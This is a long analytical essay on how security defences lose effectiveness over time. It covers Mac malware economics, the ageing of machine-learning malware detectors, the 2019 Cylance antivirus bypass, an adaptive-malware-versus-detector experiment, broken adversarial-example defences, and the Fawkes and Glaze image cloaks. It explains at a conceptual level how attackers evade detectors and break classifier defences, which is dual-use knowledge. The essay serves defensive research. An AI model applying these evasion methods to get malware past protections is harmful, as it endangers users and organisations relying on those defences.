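Published accounts of the assumptions differ. TUAW's *Malware, Macs, and crying wolf* (2011) gives the ones above, with 80 per cent detection on PCs and no antivirus software on Macs. Arce (2016), in *Malware and Market Share*, attributes to O'Donnell an example that applies the 80 per cent figure to Macs instead. Macs have 4 per cent of the market and Windows 85 per cent, and attackers concentrate on Windows unless it is more than 99 per cent secure. Arce also mentions an assumption that the two platforms are equally secure, but that would put the threshold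 at one half, so the one-sixth figure only makes sense if Macs are undefended.

Another published number is probably a slip. Computerwoche's interview with O'Donnell, *Mac malware goes from game to serious*, puts the threshold at about 6 per cent if antivirus software detects 90 per cent of attacks, but the formula gives 9.1 per cent. A threshold of 6 per cent would require a detection rate close to 94 per cent.

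### Flashback arrives early

By the time O'Donnell published, security companies had been forecasting a wave of Mac malware for years. SecurityWeek's *Don't Panic Over Latest Mac Malware Story* lists five that had wrongly predicted one since 2005, and adds that they also sold protection against it. When fake security software for Macs appeared in January 2008, Naraine (2008), in *Mac Malware Arrives with Market Share Gains*, already saw a tipping point. Yet in late 2010 the security firm Sophos was recording only one or two attacks on Macs a week, compared with tens of thousands a day on Windows, according to Fortune's *Is Mac under a virus attack* (2011).

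According to the security site Securelist, the "Month of Apple Bugs" in 2007 showed that the Mac's operating system and its supporting software had plenty of flaws that attackers could use.

In the spring of 2012 a program called Flashback infected more than half a million Macs. Its makers began in February with older flaws in Java, which many websites used to run programs. Silicon UK's *Mac Attack* recounts that they switched to a newer flaw after 16 March. Oracle, which develops Java, had repaired that flaw in February, but Apple distributed its own version of Java and did not repair it until 3 April. Doctor Web's *A chronology of the BackDoor.Flashback.39 epidemic* puts the number of infected Macs at 550,000 on 4 April and over 650,000 six days later.

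;login:'s *Musings* (2012) puts the Mac's market share at about 11 per cent, below the threshold of 16.6 per cent, and says that Mac users should have been safe for a while longer. By that figure the prediction failed, but the Mac's share varied by country. Securelist puts it at just over 5 per cent worldwide in 2011, while TUAW cites web traffic from February 2011 that gave between 11.7 and 17.6 per cent in some countries, including the United States and Canada. Doctor Web's *About Flashback* places 76 per cent of the infected machines in those two countries. If the attackers were mainly after North American victims, the Mac's share there may have been close to the threshold, or even past it.

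The detection rate is equally open to dispute. Solving the formula for *d* shows how effective PC antivirus software must have been for Macs to be worth attacking. The required rate is about 95 per cent if the Mac share was 5 per cent, about 88 if it was 11 per cent, and about 79 if it was 17.6 per cent. All of these rates are conceivable, so the outbreak can't refute the model unless someone first establishes both the Mac share and the detection rate. It does count against the idea that Mac owners were safe while the Mac share was below one sixth.

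Objective-See, a Mac security site, noted in one of its later yearly reviews such a large increase in new Mac malware that it began sorting the samples by type. Counts like this show that attackers are interested in Macs, but not that they prefer Macs to PCs, as O'Donnell's inequality requires. Testing that would take comparable figures for successful attacks on both.

### Tools, the value of a victim and the choice of target

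The model leaves out the resources attackers need, though switching platforms takes a lot of them. Tikkanen, a security specialist quoted in Scientific American's *Big Mac Attack*, saw no big difference in security between recent versions of Windows and the Mac's system. He thought there were few Mac attacks because criminals could buy Windows malware on an established black market, but had to learn new skills and build their own tools to attack Macs. For the work-averse attackers that Allodi and colleagues describe, the first Mac attack takes a lot of work and the next ones very little.

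Someone who sells a ready-made tool removes most of that work for everybody at once. In May 2011 Krebs on Security (2011) reported on a kit called Weyland-Yutani BOT, marketed by its seller as the first of its kind for the Mac. Such kits let a buyer without programming skills assemble malware and manage the infected computers from a web page. The kit made the Mac easier to attack, even though the Mac's market share had not jumped that month. Defences that Apple had only just introduced also proved easy to get round. MacRumors' *Apple and Mac Defender Malware Authors Continue Cat and Mouse Game* (2011) reports that when Apple updated its malware detection that spring, the makers of the fake antivirus program Mac Defender released a version within hours that evaded it, and Apple needed up to a day to respond.

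O'Donnell also assumed that a hacked Mac is worth exactly as much as a hacked PC, though he told Computerwoche that this would be less likely to hold for phones. If a Mac victim is instead worth *v* times as much as a PC victim, the threshold becomes (1 − *d*) ÷ (*v* + 1 − *d*). With 80 per cent detection, Macs would attract attackers at 9.1 per cent of the market if they were worth twice as much as PCs, and at 28.6 per cent if they were worth half as much. This uncertainty matters more than the difference between the published market shares.

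A more basic problem is that the inequality compares Macs with PCs, as if every attacker had to pick the better of the two. Someone deciding whether to write Mac malware only needs it to earn more than it costs, or more than they could earn by spending the time on something else. When thousands of criminals are already competing for the same Windows machines, a newcomer may do better in the smaller, emptier market. That would explain how Flashback could be profitable at 11 per cent or even at 5, and why attacks on Windows continued. Greylisting fits the same account, since Kelihos's developers apparently found retrying worthwhile while other spammers did without it.

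Users can change the shares too, and O'Donnell's model leaves their choices out. Arce's 2016 model adds them. Users prefer a platform that many others use, but a successful attack takes away the benefit, and the market settles where

(share of platform 1) ÷ (share of platform 2) = √(vulnerability of platform 2 ÷ vulnerability of platform 1)

Vulnerability here means the chance that an attack succeeds. A safer platform gains users, and a larger platform attracts more attackers. *Cybersecurity and Market Share in Digital Ecosystems with Network Externalities* (Arce, 2026) presents a later version of the model, in which platforms also choose their level of security and attackers still favour platforms with a larger market share. A platform that is safe because it is small would therefore become less safe if advertising its safety brought in more users.

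The direction of the effect is believable, but the formula fits actual figures poorly. Arce gives Windows about 91 per cent of the PC market in April 2016 and the Mac 7.5 per cent, a ratio of roughly 12 to 1. Squaring that ratio implies that an attack was nearly 150 times as likely to succeed on a Mac as on a Windows PC. That is hard to reconcile with Tikkanen's view that the two systems were about equally secure.

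## Machine-learning malware detectors after release

O'Donnell's model of Mac malware assumes that antivirus software stops a fixed share of attacks. For machine-learning detectors, that share usually falls over time, because malware changes after the training examples are collected.

Developers of a machine-learning malware detector collect programs that analysts or existing antivirus products have labelled malicious or harmless. They reduce each program to a list of features, such as the permissions an Android app requests and the system functions it calls. A learning algorithm then finds combinations of features that are more common in malware. The detector uses a new program's features to give it a score between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. It can catch malware that no analyst has seen, as long as that malware resembles malware in the collection.

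### Testing in time order

Researchers often test a detector by training it on a random portion of the labelled programs and counting its mistakes on the rest. This test is too easy for malware. Malicious programs come in families of close relatives, and a random split usually puts some members of each family in the training set. It also lets the detector learn from programs written in 2016 before classifying ones from 2014. A detector in use has no training examples from families that appear after its training ends.

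In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) measured how much worse malware detectors perform on apps newer than those they were trained on. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10 per cent of them malicious, which was their estimate for Android apps in general. They then retested two well-known research detectors, Drebin and MaMaDroid, using the *F1 score*, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of malware that the detector catches). A perfect detector scores 1. When the apps were split at random into training and test sets, Drebin scored 0.91 and MaMaDroid 0.83. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on those from 2015 and 2016, the scores were 0.58 and 0.32.

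Some of that drop may come from smaller training sets rather than from time, because the random splits left about twice as many apps to train on. But the order of the training and test apps also matters. When detectors trained on later apps were used to find earlier malware, they scored 0.76 and 0.49.

The proportion of malware among the apps also affects the score. MaMaDroid's developers had reported scores of up to 0.99 on a collection that was 86 per cent malware. With few harmless apps, a detector can raise few false alarms, so its precision rises even if it is no better at telling malware from harmless apps. When Pendlebury and colleagues trained and tested MaMaDroid on sets that were 90 per cent malware, it scored 0.96 even though the test apps were newer than the training apps.

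### Area Under Time

A single score for two years hides any decline within them. Pendlebury and colleagues therefore score each month separately and combine the results in a measure called *Area Under Time* (AUT). It is the average height of the line that joins the monthly scores:

AUT = [(f₁ + f₂) ÷ 2 + (f₂ + f₃) ÷ 2 + … + (f₍N−1₎ + f₍N₎) ÷ 2] ÷ (N − 1)

Here f₁ to f₍N₎ are the detector's scores for N successive months. If it scores 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 in three successive months, the averages of neighbouring months are 0.85 and 0.75, and the AUT is the mean of those two averages, 0.8.

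A detector that stays at 0.8 gets the same AUT as one that improves from 0.7 to 0.9. AUT measures how well a detector performed over a period but not how fast it got worse, so it can't replace survival analysis for estimating when a detector will fail. Over 24 months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a deep-learning detector that used Drebin's features. Drebin outperformed the deep-learning detector for the first few months, so an owner who updates often might reasonably prefer Drebin.

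### Twelve years of apps and twelve weeks of files

Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025) followed the decline for much longer in *LAMDA*, using just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025. They trained several common types of detector on apps from 2013 and 2014. One of them, LightGBM, had an F1 score of 97.5 (out of 100) on held-out apps from the same two years, 59.5 on apps from 2016 and 2017, and 47.2 on apps from 2018 to 2025.

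The mix of apps probably exaggerates this fall. Haque and colleagues wanted equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps for each year, but found too few malicious ones for 2017 and for 2023 to 2025. They highlight sharp drops in 2017 and 2024, when the shortage of malware would have lowered the F1 score anyway. The share of malware the detector missed does not depend on the mix, and it rose from 1.7 per cent to 50.5 and then 64.1. So the decline is real, though its timing is less certain. It was also uneven, with higher scores from 2019 to 2022 than in 2018.

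A detector may lose hardly any accuracy over a few months. In *EMBER2024*, Joyce, Zak and colleagues (2025) trained one on a year of files for Windows, Android and other systems, then tested it on files from the next 12 weeks. It caught 94.5 per cent of the malware with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent.

### Ageing and deliberate evasion

Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) point out in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* that attackers modify malware to add functions or to avoid detection. A detector that gets worse because malware has new functions, or because a new version of Android has changed what all apps look like, is ageing, and would have aged just as fast if no attacker had heard of it. Only the changes that attackers make to get past this detector use up its novelty advantage. Both causes can produce the same fall in scores,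 so the scores alone don't show which one is responsible.

Dates can sometimes help show whether malware was written to evade a particular detector. MaMaDroid became public only in December 2016, the last month of Pendlebury and colleagues' data, so the malware it missed can hardly have been written to evade it. The malware's developers may have been trying to evade other detectors, though, and some of the changes they made to do so could have misled MaMaDroid as well.

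A cleaner test would be to train two similar detectors on the same data, release one and keep the other secret. If both got worse at the same rate, the cause would be ageing. If the released one got worse faster, attackers would probably have adapted to it.

The behaviour of malware writers also suggests that they adapt to detectors deliberately. *Trident* (2026) cites a finding that they often submit early versions of their programs to public detection tools, presumably to learn which ones get caught. Some changes to malware have no obvious use except concealment. For example, Haque and colleagues mention the Android trojan SoumniBot, which disguises the file that describes an app to the operating system.

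Joyce and colleagues tested a detector on evasive malware and on malware from families missing from its training data. The evasive set contained 6,315 malicious files that about 70 antivirus products all missed at first, but that at least five later detected. The detector's area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect, was 0.997 on the ordinary test files, 0.899 on the unfamiliar families, and 0.572 on the evasive files.

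This measure falls when malware is rare, which accounts for part of the drop from 0.997. Rarity can't account for all of it, because the new families made up a smaller share of their test than the missed files did of theirs, and the detector still did much better on the new families. The missed files weren't especially recent either, since they came from the whole collection period, including the year of training data. The intentions of the people who wrote them are unknown. If they were trying to evade anything, it was the antivirus products, because they had never seen this detector, but the files that got past those products were also hard for it to detect.

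### The Cylance bypass of 2019

In July 2019 researchers at the security firm Skylight Cyber published a way to get malware past CylancePROTECT, a machine-learning antivirus product. They made malicious files look harmless to the product by adding material to them, without rewriting the malware. SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass* reports that this worked on all of the top 10 malware programs for May 2019 and on close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384. The detector's ageing can't explain the result, because neither the detector nor the malware's behaviour had changed.

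CERT/CC, which coordinates reports of security flaws, puts the success rate at about 85 per cent and says Cylance, the vendor, found 50 per cent in its own tests. CERT/CC considers the effort required of an attacker low at either rate. If the product had caught all of these files before the change, its novelty advantage was at least 50 percentage points by Cylance's figure.

One of the researchers who bypassed CylancePROTECT told SearchSecurity that the analysis, the bypass and the blog post took about a week in total. The product had been on sale for several years by then, but how long the researchers needed is better evidence of its strength than how long it had been on the market.

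The researchers published on 18 July without first warning BlackBerry Cylance, because they did not regard the bypass as a software vulnerability. The company confirmed the problem and promised a fix within days (BlackBerry Cylance, 2019). On 21 July it added that the bypass was not universal and affected one anti-malware component in certain circumstances. By then it had corrected the scoring on its cloud servers, but customers still had to wait a few days for new software on their own computers.

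### Whetstones: malware that adapts in rounds

Luo (2026), in *Whetstones*, built an adaptive malware program and a detector to catch it, and ran them against each other on isolated virtual machines. The detector looks at behaviour, using a small language model that learns which sequences of events are normal on a computer and a separate check for programs that act at suspiciously regular intervals, as the malware did.

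The malware had already run undetected on a machine with four other security tools, Microsoft Defender, Falco, Wazuh and Suricata. Luo calls all four commercial, but the last three are open source. Luo's own detector flagged 93 per cent of the malware's activity. The report gives this figure alongside a false-alarm rate of 3.84 per cent, measured after a short calibration on machines new to the detector. But in the test that compared the detector's parts, the complete detector flagged 93 per cent of the malware's activity and also 24.7 per cent of harmless events, a false-alarm rate few owners would tolerate.

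Luo then created variants of the malware and let the defence kill the ones it found. Four rounds took place:

| Round | Defence | Variants | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | Conventional detection rules | 6, at two levels of defence | No alerts; all survived |
| R2 | Timing checks every 90 seconds; file sweep after 300 | 9 | None survived |
| G0 | Timing checks; file sweep put off to 900 seconds | 8 | The longest-lived lasted 468 seconds |
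| G1 | Timing checks; file sweep after 480 seconds | 8 | One survived all three runs, another two of three |

For the last round, Luo lifted restrictions on the malware's timing and on where it kept its files. The variant that took advantage of both changes completed its tasks in all three ten-minute runs, and no timing check caught it. The file sweep deleted some of its files, but the program was already running in memory and continued. Luo proposes a second sweep a minute later but has not yet tested it.

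Luo chose which restrictions to lift and which eight variants to compare, so the round looks more like a planned experiment than evolution, although Luo attributes the winning combination to "blind selection". Luo also built both the detector and the malware, so the malware's designer was unusually well informed.

Malware that evaded the timing check still left other signs. In a separate experiment, Luo kept the average pace of the malware's actions constant and made the intervals between them more irregular. The malware escaped the timing check in two of four settings, but the language model still classed about 9 per cent of its events as unusual, compared with 2.7 per cent of harmless ones. A difference that large over some 350 events is very unlikely to be due to chance. Luo calculates that a defender who kept a running total of unusual events would detect such malware after about 240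 events, however slowly they came. So far, this count has been used only to analyse recorded data.

Luo also tested the detector on recordings of staged attacks on Windows computers, where it caught between 23 and 87 per cent of the malicious events. False alarms on computers not under attack rose from zero on the day of the training data to about 24 per cent a week later, then fell to about 5 per cent two days after that. Luo attributes the rise to drift and describes the rate as highest on the most distant day, but the later fall contradicts that description and means age alone can't be the cause.

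The study does not show how the contest would develop over a longer period. Luo has planned but not yet run tests lasting several days and tests against an attack program that someone else built.

### Retraining, its cost and its lag

A defender can respond to the decline by training the detector again on recent programs, but somebody has to label them first. Pendlebury and colleagues retrained their detectors every month and compared the cost with the benefit. They cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 programs a day by hand, which gives the working days in this table:

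| Apps labelled over 24 months | Days of labelling | AUT, Drebin | AUT, MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| 709 (1%) | 9 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| 7,189 (10%) | 90 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| 71,988 (all) | 900 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

Labelling one app in a hundred gave Drebin more than half the benefit of labelling them all, because the researchers picked the apps the detector was least certain about. Labelling every app would have taken longer than the two years in question, and Drebin would still have scored below the 0.91 it reached with random splits.

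Newer methods reduce the labelling work further. In *Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time*, Minnei, Manca and colleagues (2026) have experts label the most informative programs and let the detector label those it is confident about. They report that this cuts manual labelling by up to 90 per cent, and that the detector performs about as well as when everything is labelled by hand.

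Berruz Chungata and colleagues instead retrain only when the features of new samples change noticeably. This was nearly as accurate as constant retraining and required far fewer new models. However, their detectors distinguished between malware families rather than between malware and harmless programs. The researchers also tuned the detectors on the test samples, so the accuracy figures are optimistic.

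Retraining also comes late. An owner who waits for errors to show that it is needed must first have correct labels, which *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) notes typically arrive after a significant delay. Joyce and colleagues waited at least 30 days before rescanning files to settle their labels, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that antivirus verdicts take about a year to become stable. A new malware family has to spread before there are enough examples to learn from. The system in *FARM* (2026) makes quick provisional adjustments but does not retrain fully until it has 100 samples of a new family.

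Luo argues that frequent updates are worthwhile even when each one improves detection only slightly, because attackers have to start learning again. None of the four rounds tested this claim. Attackers may not have to start from scratch if a retrained detector still relies on the features they have learned to manipulate.

Deliberate evasion also causes a problem for methods that save analysts' time by sending them only the programs the detector is uncertain about. A successful evasion can make the detector confident that a malicious program is harmless, so no analyst checks it. Minnei and colleagues' method could then add the program to the training data with the wrong label, and they warn that such errors can reinforce themselves. A defender can reduce the risk by having analysts also check some programs at random, though this takes up some of the time saved.

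## Defences for image classifiers, from defensive distillation to image cloaking

The researchers who got malware past CylancePROTECT changed the detector's verdict without changing what the malware did. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. An *adversarial example* is a picture altered so slightly that a person still sees a car, but the classifier reports a cat. Researchers have been publishing defences against such pictures, and attacks on those defences, for over a decade. Both sides usually release their code, so it is easier than with malware to say when a defence failed and by how much.

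The threat model must limit how much the attacker can change an image, or the attacker could simply replace a picture of a car with one of a cat. Some researchers limit the number of pixels changed, while others limit the total change or the largest change to any one pixel. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, a common limit is 8 steps per pixel on a brightness scale of 0 to 255. Most of the defences below are claimed to hold within such a limit against white-box attackers, who have the complete model.

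Most attacks follow the *gradient*, which gives the direction in which to change each pixel so that the classifier's error grows fastest. The attacker takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats this up to several thousand times:

new picture = limit(current picture + step size × sign of the gradient)

### Defensive distillation, 2015 to 2016

*Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, November 2015) proposed training two classifiers of the same size, one after the other. The first learns from ordinary labels. The second learns from the probabilities that the first assigns, so the label of a handwritten 7 might become "80 per cent 7, 20 per cent 1". The paper tested this defence against an existing attack that alters a picture so that the classifier assigns it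 to a class the attacker has chosen. The defence cut the attack's success rate from 95.89 to 0.45 per cent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent on CIFAR-10.

Distillation also shrank the gradients, by a factor of up to 10³⁰. Papernot and colleagues took this as a sign that the classifier had become far less sensitive to small changes. The real reason lies in the classifier's last step, which turns a raw score *z* for each class into a probability:

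probability of class *i* = exp(*zᵢ* ÷ *T*) ÷ sum of exp(*zⱼ* ÷ *T*) over all classes *j*

*T* is a constant called the temperature, normally 1. Defensive distillation sets it to as much as 100 during training and back to 1 afterwards. To give confident answers in training despite the division by 100, the classifier learns raw scores about 100 times as large. Suppose an ordinary classifier scores "7" 5 points above "1", which gives "1" a probability of a little under 1 per cent. After distillation the lead is about 500 points, and the probability of "1" is so small that the computer rounds it, and then the gradient, to zero. The attack then has no direction to follow. But multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change which class scores highest, so the pictures that fool the classifier still exist.

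In July 2016, eight months after the defence appeared, Carlini and Wagner (2016) reported a modified attack in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*. They divided the scores by *T* again before computing the gradient and made two other small changes. The modified attack succeeded on 96.4 per cent of digits, altering under 5 per cent of the pixels on average. The novelty advantage was therefore about 96 percentage points, nearly all the protection the defence had seemed to provide. The same attack succeeded on only 86 per cent of digits when the classifier had no defence, although Carlini and Wagner say this comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distillation.

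That same month Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that their defence also stopped a second existing attack, the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single step along the gradient. The result was correct, but it did not show that the defence was secure, because another attack already defeated it. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, later found that dividing by *T* does not make the fast gradient sign method work, though they could not explain why. By August they had three new attacks that succeeded on every picture they tried.

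Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation added almost no value, though they did measure some benefit. On CIFAR-10, by two of their three measures, their attacks needed changes about 80 per cent larger on average to fool the distilled classifier than the ordinary one. Even so, the largest change to any pixel was only about 6 brightness steps out of 255, which a person would hardly notice.

### Seven defences in three days

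By 2018 researchers routinely tested new defences against multi-step attacks, and several newer ones seemed to withstand them. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that the machine-learning conference ICLR had accepted that year, all of which claimed to resist white-box attackers. It left out two papers with mathematical proofs of robustness and one that claimed only to resist attackers without access to the model. Seven of the nine defences relied on *obfuscated gradients*, which is gradient masking built into a defence's design. The paper's attacks broke six of those seven completely and the other partly.

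One way to remove the useful gradient is thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A small increase in brightness usually leaves the row unchanged, and when the row does change, it changes abruptly, so there is no useful slope. Athalye and colleagues ran the defence normally but calculated the gradient as if the encoding changed smoothly with brightness. This gradient is slightly wrong at every step, but good enough for the attack to work over many steps.

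Other defences use randomness. One resizes and pads each picture at random, so a gradient calculated for one random choice is unreliable for the next. Its developers had considered an attack covering many random choices but dismissed it as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues broke the defence by averaging the gradient over random samples. Some defences instead pass the picture through a very long chain of calculations, which makes the gradient shrink to almost nothing or grow too large to use. PixelDefend does this when it tries to clean a picture before classifying it. To attack it, Athalye and colleagues replaced the chain with a simple approximation when calculating the gradient.

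The table gives the share of pictures that the classifier still labelled correctly under attack.

| Defence | Pictures | Makers' result | Adapted attack | Difference, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% | 50 |
| The same, with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% | 50 |
| Image transformations | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% | over 60 |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% | about 33 |
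| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% | 37 |

Defense-GAN, the one defence that the attack only partly broke, also cleans pictures before classifying them. The attack worked on 45 per cent of its pictures. Athalye and colleagues found that some pictures would fool a perfect version of the cleaner every time. The real one did better only because its imperfect cleaning spoiled some of the attacks. Another of the seven was a detector of adversarial examples, which its makers did not intend as a defence. It missed high-confidence examples even when the attacker had made them without knowing about the detector, so a stronger static attack was enough to defeat it.

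Tom Simonite reported in Wired in March 2018, in an article carried by Zeus News, that Athalye announced the seven breaks three days after ICLR announced its selection. Attackers could have started months earlier, though, because ICLR puts submissions online while they are still under review. Athalye and colleagues also had a general way to deal with each kind of missing gradient, which let them use one technique against several defences instead of devising seven separate attacks.

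### Why adaptive testing did not prevent the next thirteen breaks

An obvious remedy is for researchers to test their own defences with adaptive attacks. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that hardly any defences were tested this way in 2017, about a third were in 2018, and nearly all were by 2020. They then chose thirteen defences from leading conferences and got past every one, in most cases reducing the classifier's accuracy to that of a baseline model. The researchers behind twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those behind the thirteenth did not reply.

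Many of the original tests were called adaptive but were not. Developers often tested their defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without considering what they would have to change. Because the attack had been adapted to the earlier defence, it was a static attack when used against the new one.

Other tests used attacks that searched for pictures scoring highly on a badly chosen measure of success, so even a picture with the highest possible score might not fool the classifier. Some attacks also ignored part of the defence or stopped after too few steps. Makers of complicated defences tended to test them with complicated attacks, whose failures are hard to diagnose. Tramèr and colleagues instead looked for the one or two parts that a defence depended on and aimed a simple attack at those.

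k-Winners-Take-All, one of the thirteen, shows how little had changed since distillation. It keeps only the largest values in each layer of the classifier and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which values are kept, so the output jumps and the gradient is useless. Its designers intended this effect, although Athalye and colleagues had explained two years earlier why it doesn't work as a defence.

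Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences for variety rather than at random, taking only one wherever they expected two to fail in the same way. They reported every defence they had initially selected, so they did not pick the thirteen for being breakable. The fact that all thirteen were broken is therefore strong evidence that published adaptive tests were unreliable in these years.

Breaking defences had also become technically easier. Attackers had to develop new techniques in 2018 but needed only well-known ones in 2020. What they had learned from old defences helped them break new ones faster, as with reused program code. Tramèr and colleagues still insisted that each defence needs its own attack and that nobody can automate the work of designing it.

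### Adversarial training

Two of the nine ICLR defences survived, and both were forms of *adversarial training*. In ordinary training, the classifier adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its average error on the training pictures. In the version by Aleksander Madry and colleagues, an attack first alters each picture, within the limit, so as to make the error as large as it can. The classifier then adjusts its weights to get the altered pictures right:

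choose the weights that minimise the average of [the largest error that any permitted change can cause]

Finding the largest error exactly would take too long, so the training uses the many-step gradient attack described above. The pictures that fool the classifier change as the classifier changes, so the attack has to find new ones at every stage.

Madry's classifier still labelled 47 per cent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly under the attacks of Athalye and colleagues, who could not refute its makers' claims. Years of stronger attacks have reduced the claimed figure only modestly. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) describes adversarial training as still robust in practice, while the other groups of defences listed in its review of the field were broken.

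Adversarial training leaves attackers a usable gradient, and they still succeed on about half of the pictures, but the classifier makes fewer mistakes for them to find. When the defence withstands an attack, the reason is therefore the classifier's robustness rather than a fault in the attack. Madry and colleagues had also tested their own defence for signs of an obfuscated gradient.

The strength of the attack used in adversarial training seems decisive. Thermometer encoding was also combined with adversarial training, but the attack used in training worked poorly against the encoding. The classifier learned to resist that attack, scoring 80 per cent, but scored 30 per cent under a better one. Madry's classifier did better without any encoding. Tramèr and colleagues found that several later defences also weakened adversarial training when combined with it.

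Both surviving defences had also made modest claims. Cascade adversarial training had claimed only 16 per cent accuracy under attack, and Athalye and colleagues measured 15. A buyer comparing published figures in early 2018 would have preferred several of the defences whose accuracy later fell to zero. The 47 per cent figure applies to only one limit on the attacker's changes and one collection of small pictures. Classifiers trained against one type of change remain vulnerable to others, and the training requires a lot of computation for large models and somewhat reduces accuracy on unaltered pictures.

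### Fawkes and the photographs already online

The owner of a broken classifier can replace it, but that is not possible for people who use a *cloak*, a program that alters their pictures before they publish them. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) proposed a cloak called *Fawkes* against companies that collect photographs from the web to train face recognition. Fawkes changes a person's portraits in ways that people barely notice. A recogniser trained on the altered portraits associates the person with false features, and then fails to identify them in an ordinary photograph, such as one from a security camera. By April 2021 people had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times.

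Here the cloak is the defence and the company is the attacker, and the company benefits from acting second. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, including Tramèr, 2021) points out that once a company has copied a photograph, its owner can no longer change the cloak on that copy. The company can keep it and apply any recogniser that comes out later. A person's face changes slowly enough that a portrait taken at 20 still helps to identify them at 30. To work, a cloak therefore has to defeat today's recognisers and every one that appears during those years.

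The test used about 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. In each trial, one celebrity had cloaked all their published photographs, and the recogniser had to identify that person in uncloaked ones. The cloaks worked well against WebFace, an older recogniser, which misidentified cloaked users 55 to 77 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for everyone else.

The company could adapt by training a recogniser on cloaked faces, which anybody can produce because the cloaking programs are public. A recogniser trained this way made no more errors on cloaked users than on others. A separate program could also tell cloaked pictures from normal ones with 99.8 per cent precision and recall. Alternatively, the company could ignore cloaks and wait for better recognisers. The table shows how two versions of Fawkes and a rival cloak, LowKey, performed against recognisers not trained on cloaked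 pictures.

| Cloak | Released | WebFace | Celeb1M | MagFace (March 2021) | Adapted CLIP (January 2021) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | Protects | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| LowKey | January 2021 | Protects | Protects | Protects | Fails |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Protects | Protects | Fails | Fails |

CLIP is a general image model from OpenAI, which the researchers adapted to recognise faces. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues say that techniques that appeared less than a year later broke the cloaks. But Fawkes 1.0 came out a month after a recogniser that defeats it, and LowKey came out in the same month as CLIP. Fawkes 0.3 only ever worked on the recogniser it was built to fool. So the passage of time does not explain all the failures. A cloak's makers test it on a few recognisers, and it may fail on any other, old or new.

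A further experiment with ordinary pictures does isolate the effect of time. The researchers made adversarial pictures that fooled a group of leading classifiers from 2015, then tested those pictures on other models in order of date. They fooled models from the same period but had almost no effect on later ones.

Updating the cloak did not help people who had used the old one. The Celeb1M recogniser misidentified a user every time when all of their photographs were cloaked with Fawkes 1.0, but only 6 per cent of the time when half carried the older version instead. Even one uncloaked photograph considerably weakened the protection, and most people already have some online. A company could also use photographs from before the first cloaks existed. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues therefore expect no arms race and think legislation is people's only hope.

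Their test was somewhat artificial because it used tidy, correctly aligned portraits and only one cloaked user at a time. They also chose CLIP partly because it copes well with altered pictures, and adjusted it to keep that quality, so the test did not quite represent a company that ignores cloaks. They suggest adding a secret random element to each user's cloak, in line with Kerckhoffs's principle. This might stop a company from learning everybody's cloak by running the public program. Nobody had designed such a cloak, and it would not protect users against a company that merely waits.

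The Fawkes team had expected some of this. In 2020 the University of Chicago's computer science department quoted Ben Zhao, a member of the team, as saying that there could be "short term countermeasures" but that such tools would have a significant role in the long run. The department described the aim as making unauthorised face recognition more difficult and expensive, which is more modest than preventing it. Greylisting shows that a defence can last for years if few attackers bother with it. But a spammer had to write new code to get past greylisting, whereas a company that adopts a better recogniser for its ordinary customers gets past the old cloaks with no extra effort.

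Users also take a risk, because the company's recogniser is secret and they can't see whether the cloak worked. Somebody who trusts the cloak may publish photographs they would otherwise have kept private. BGR's *This Free App Protects Your Photos From Facial Recognition* notes that Fawkes was still available several years after its release.

### Glaze and the copying of artists' styles

The group behind Fawkes published Glaze in 2023 to protect artists from image generators. It alters a digital artwork so that a generator trained on it fails to copy the artist's style. An attack called IMPRESS, which tries to remove these alterations, followed late that year. In December, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) ran the attackers' own code and reported in *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS* that the attack had several limitations.

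*Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, June 2024) described a second attack, which needed only generally available tools, such as programs that enlarge pictures. The most effective method, noisy upscaling, used such a program to remove the visible traces of Glaze, and a generator could then copy the style almost perfectly. Glaze 2.0 made larger changes to the artwork, but Hönig and colleagues found that it protected no better.

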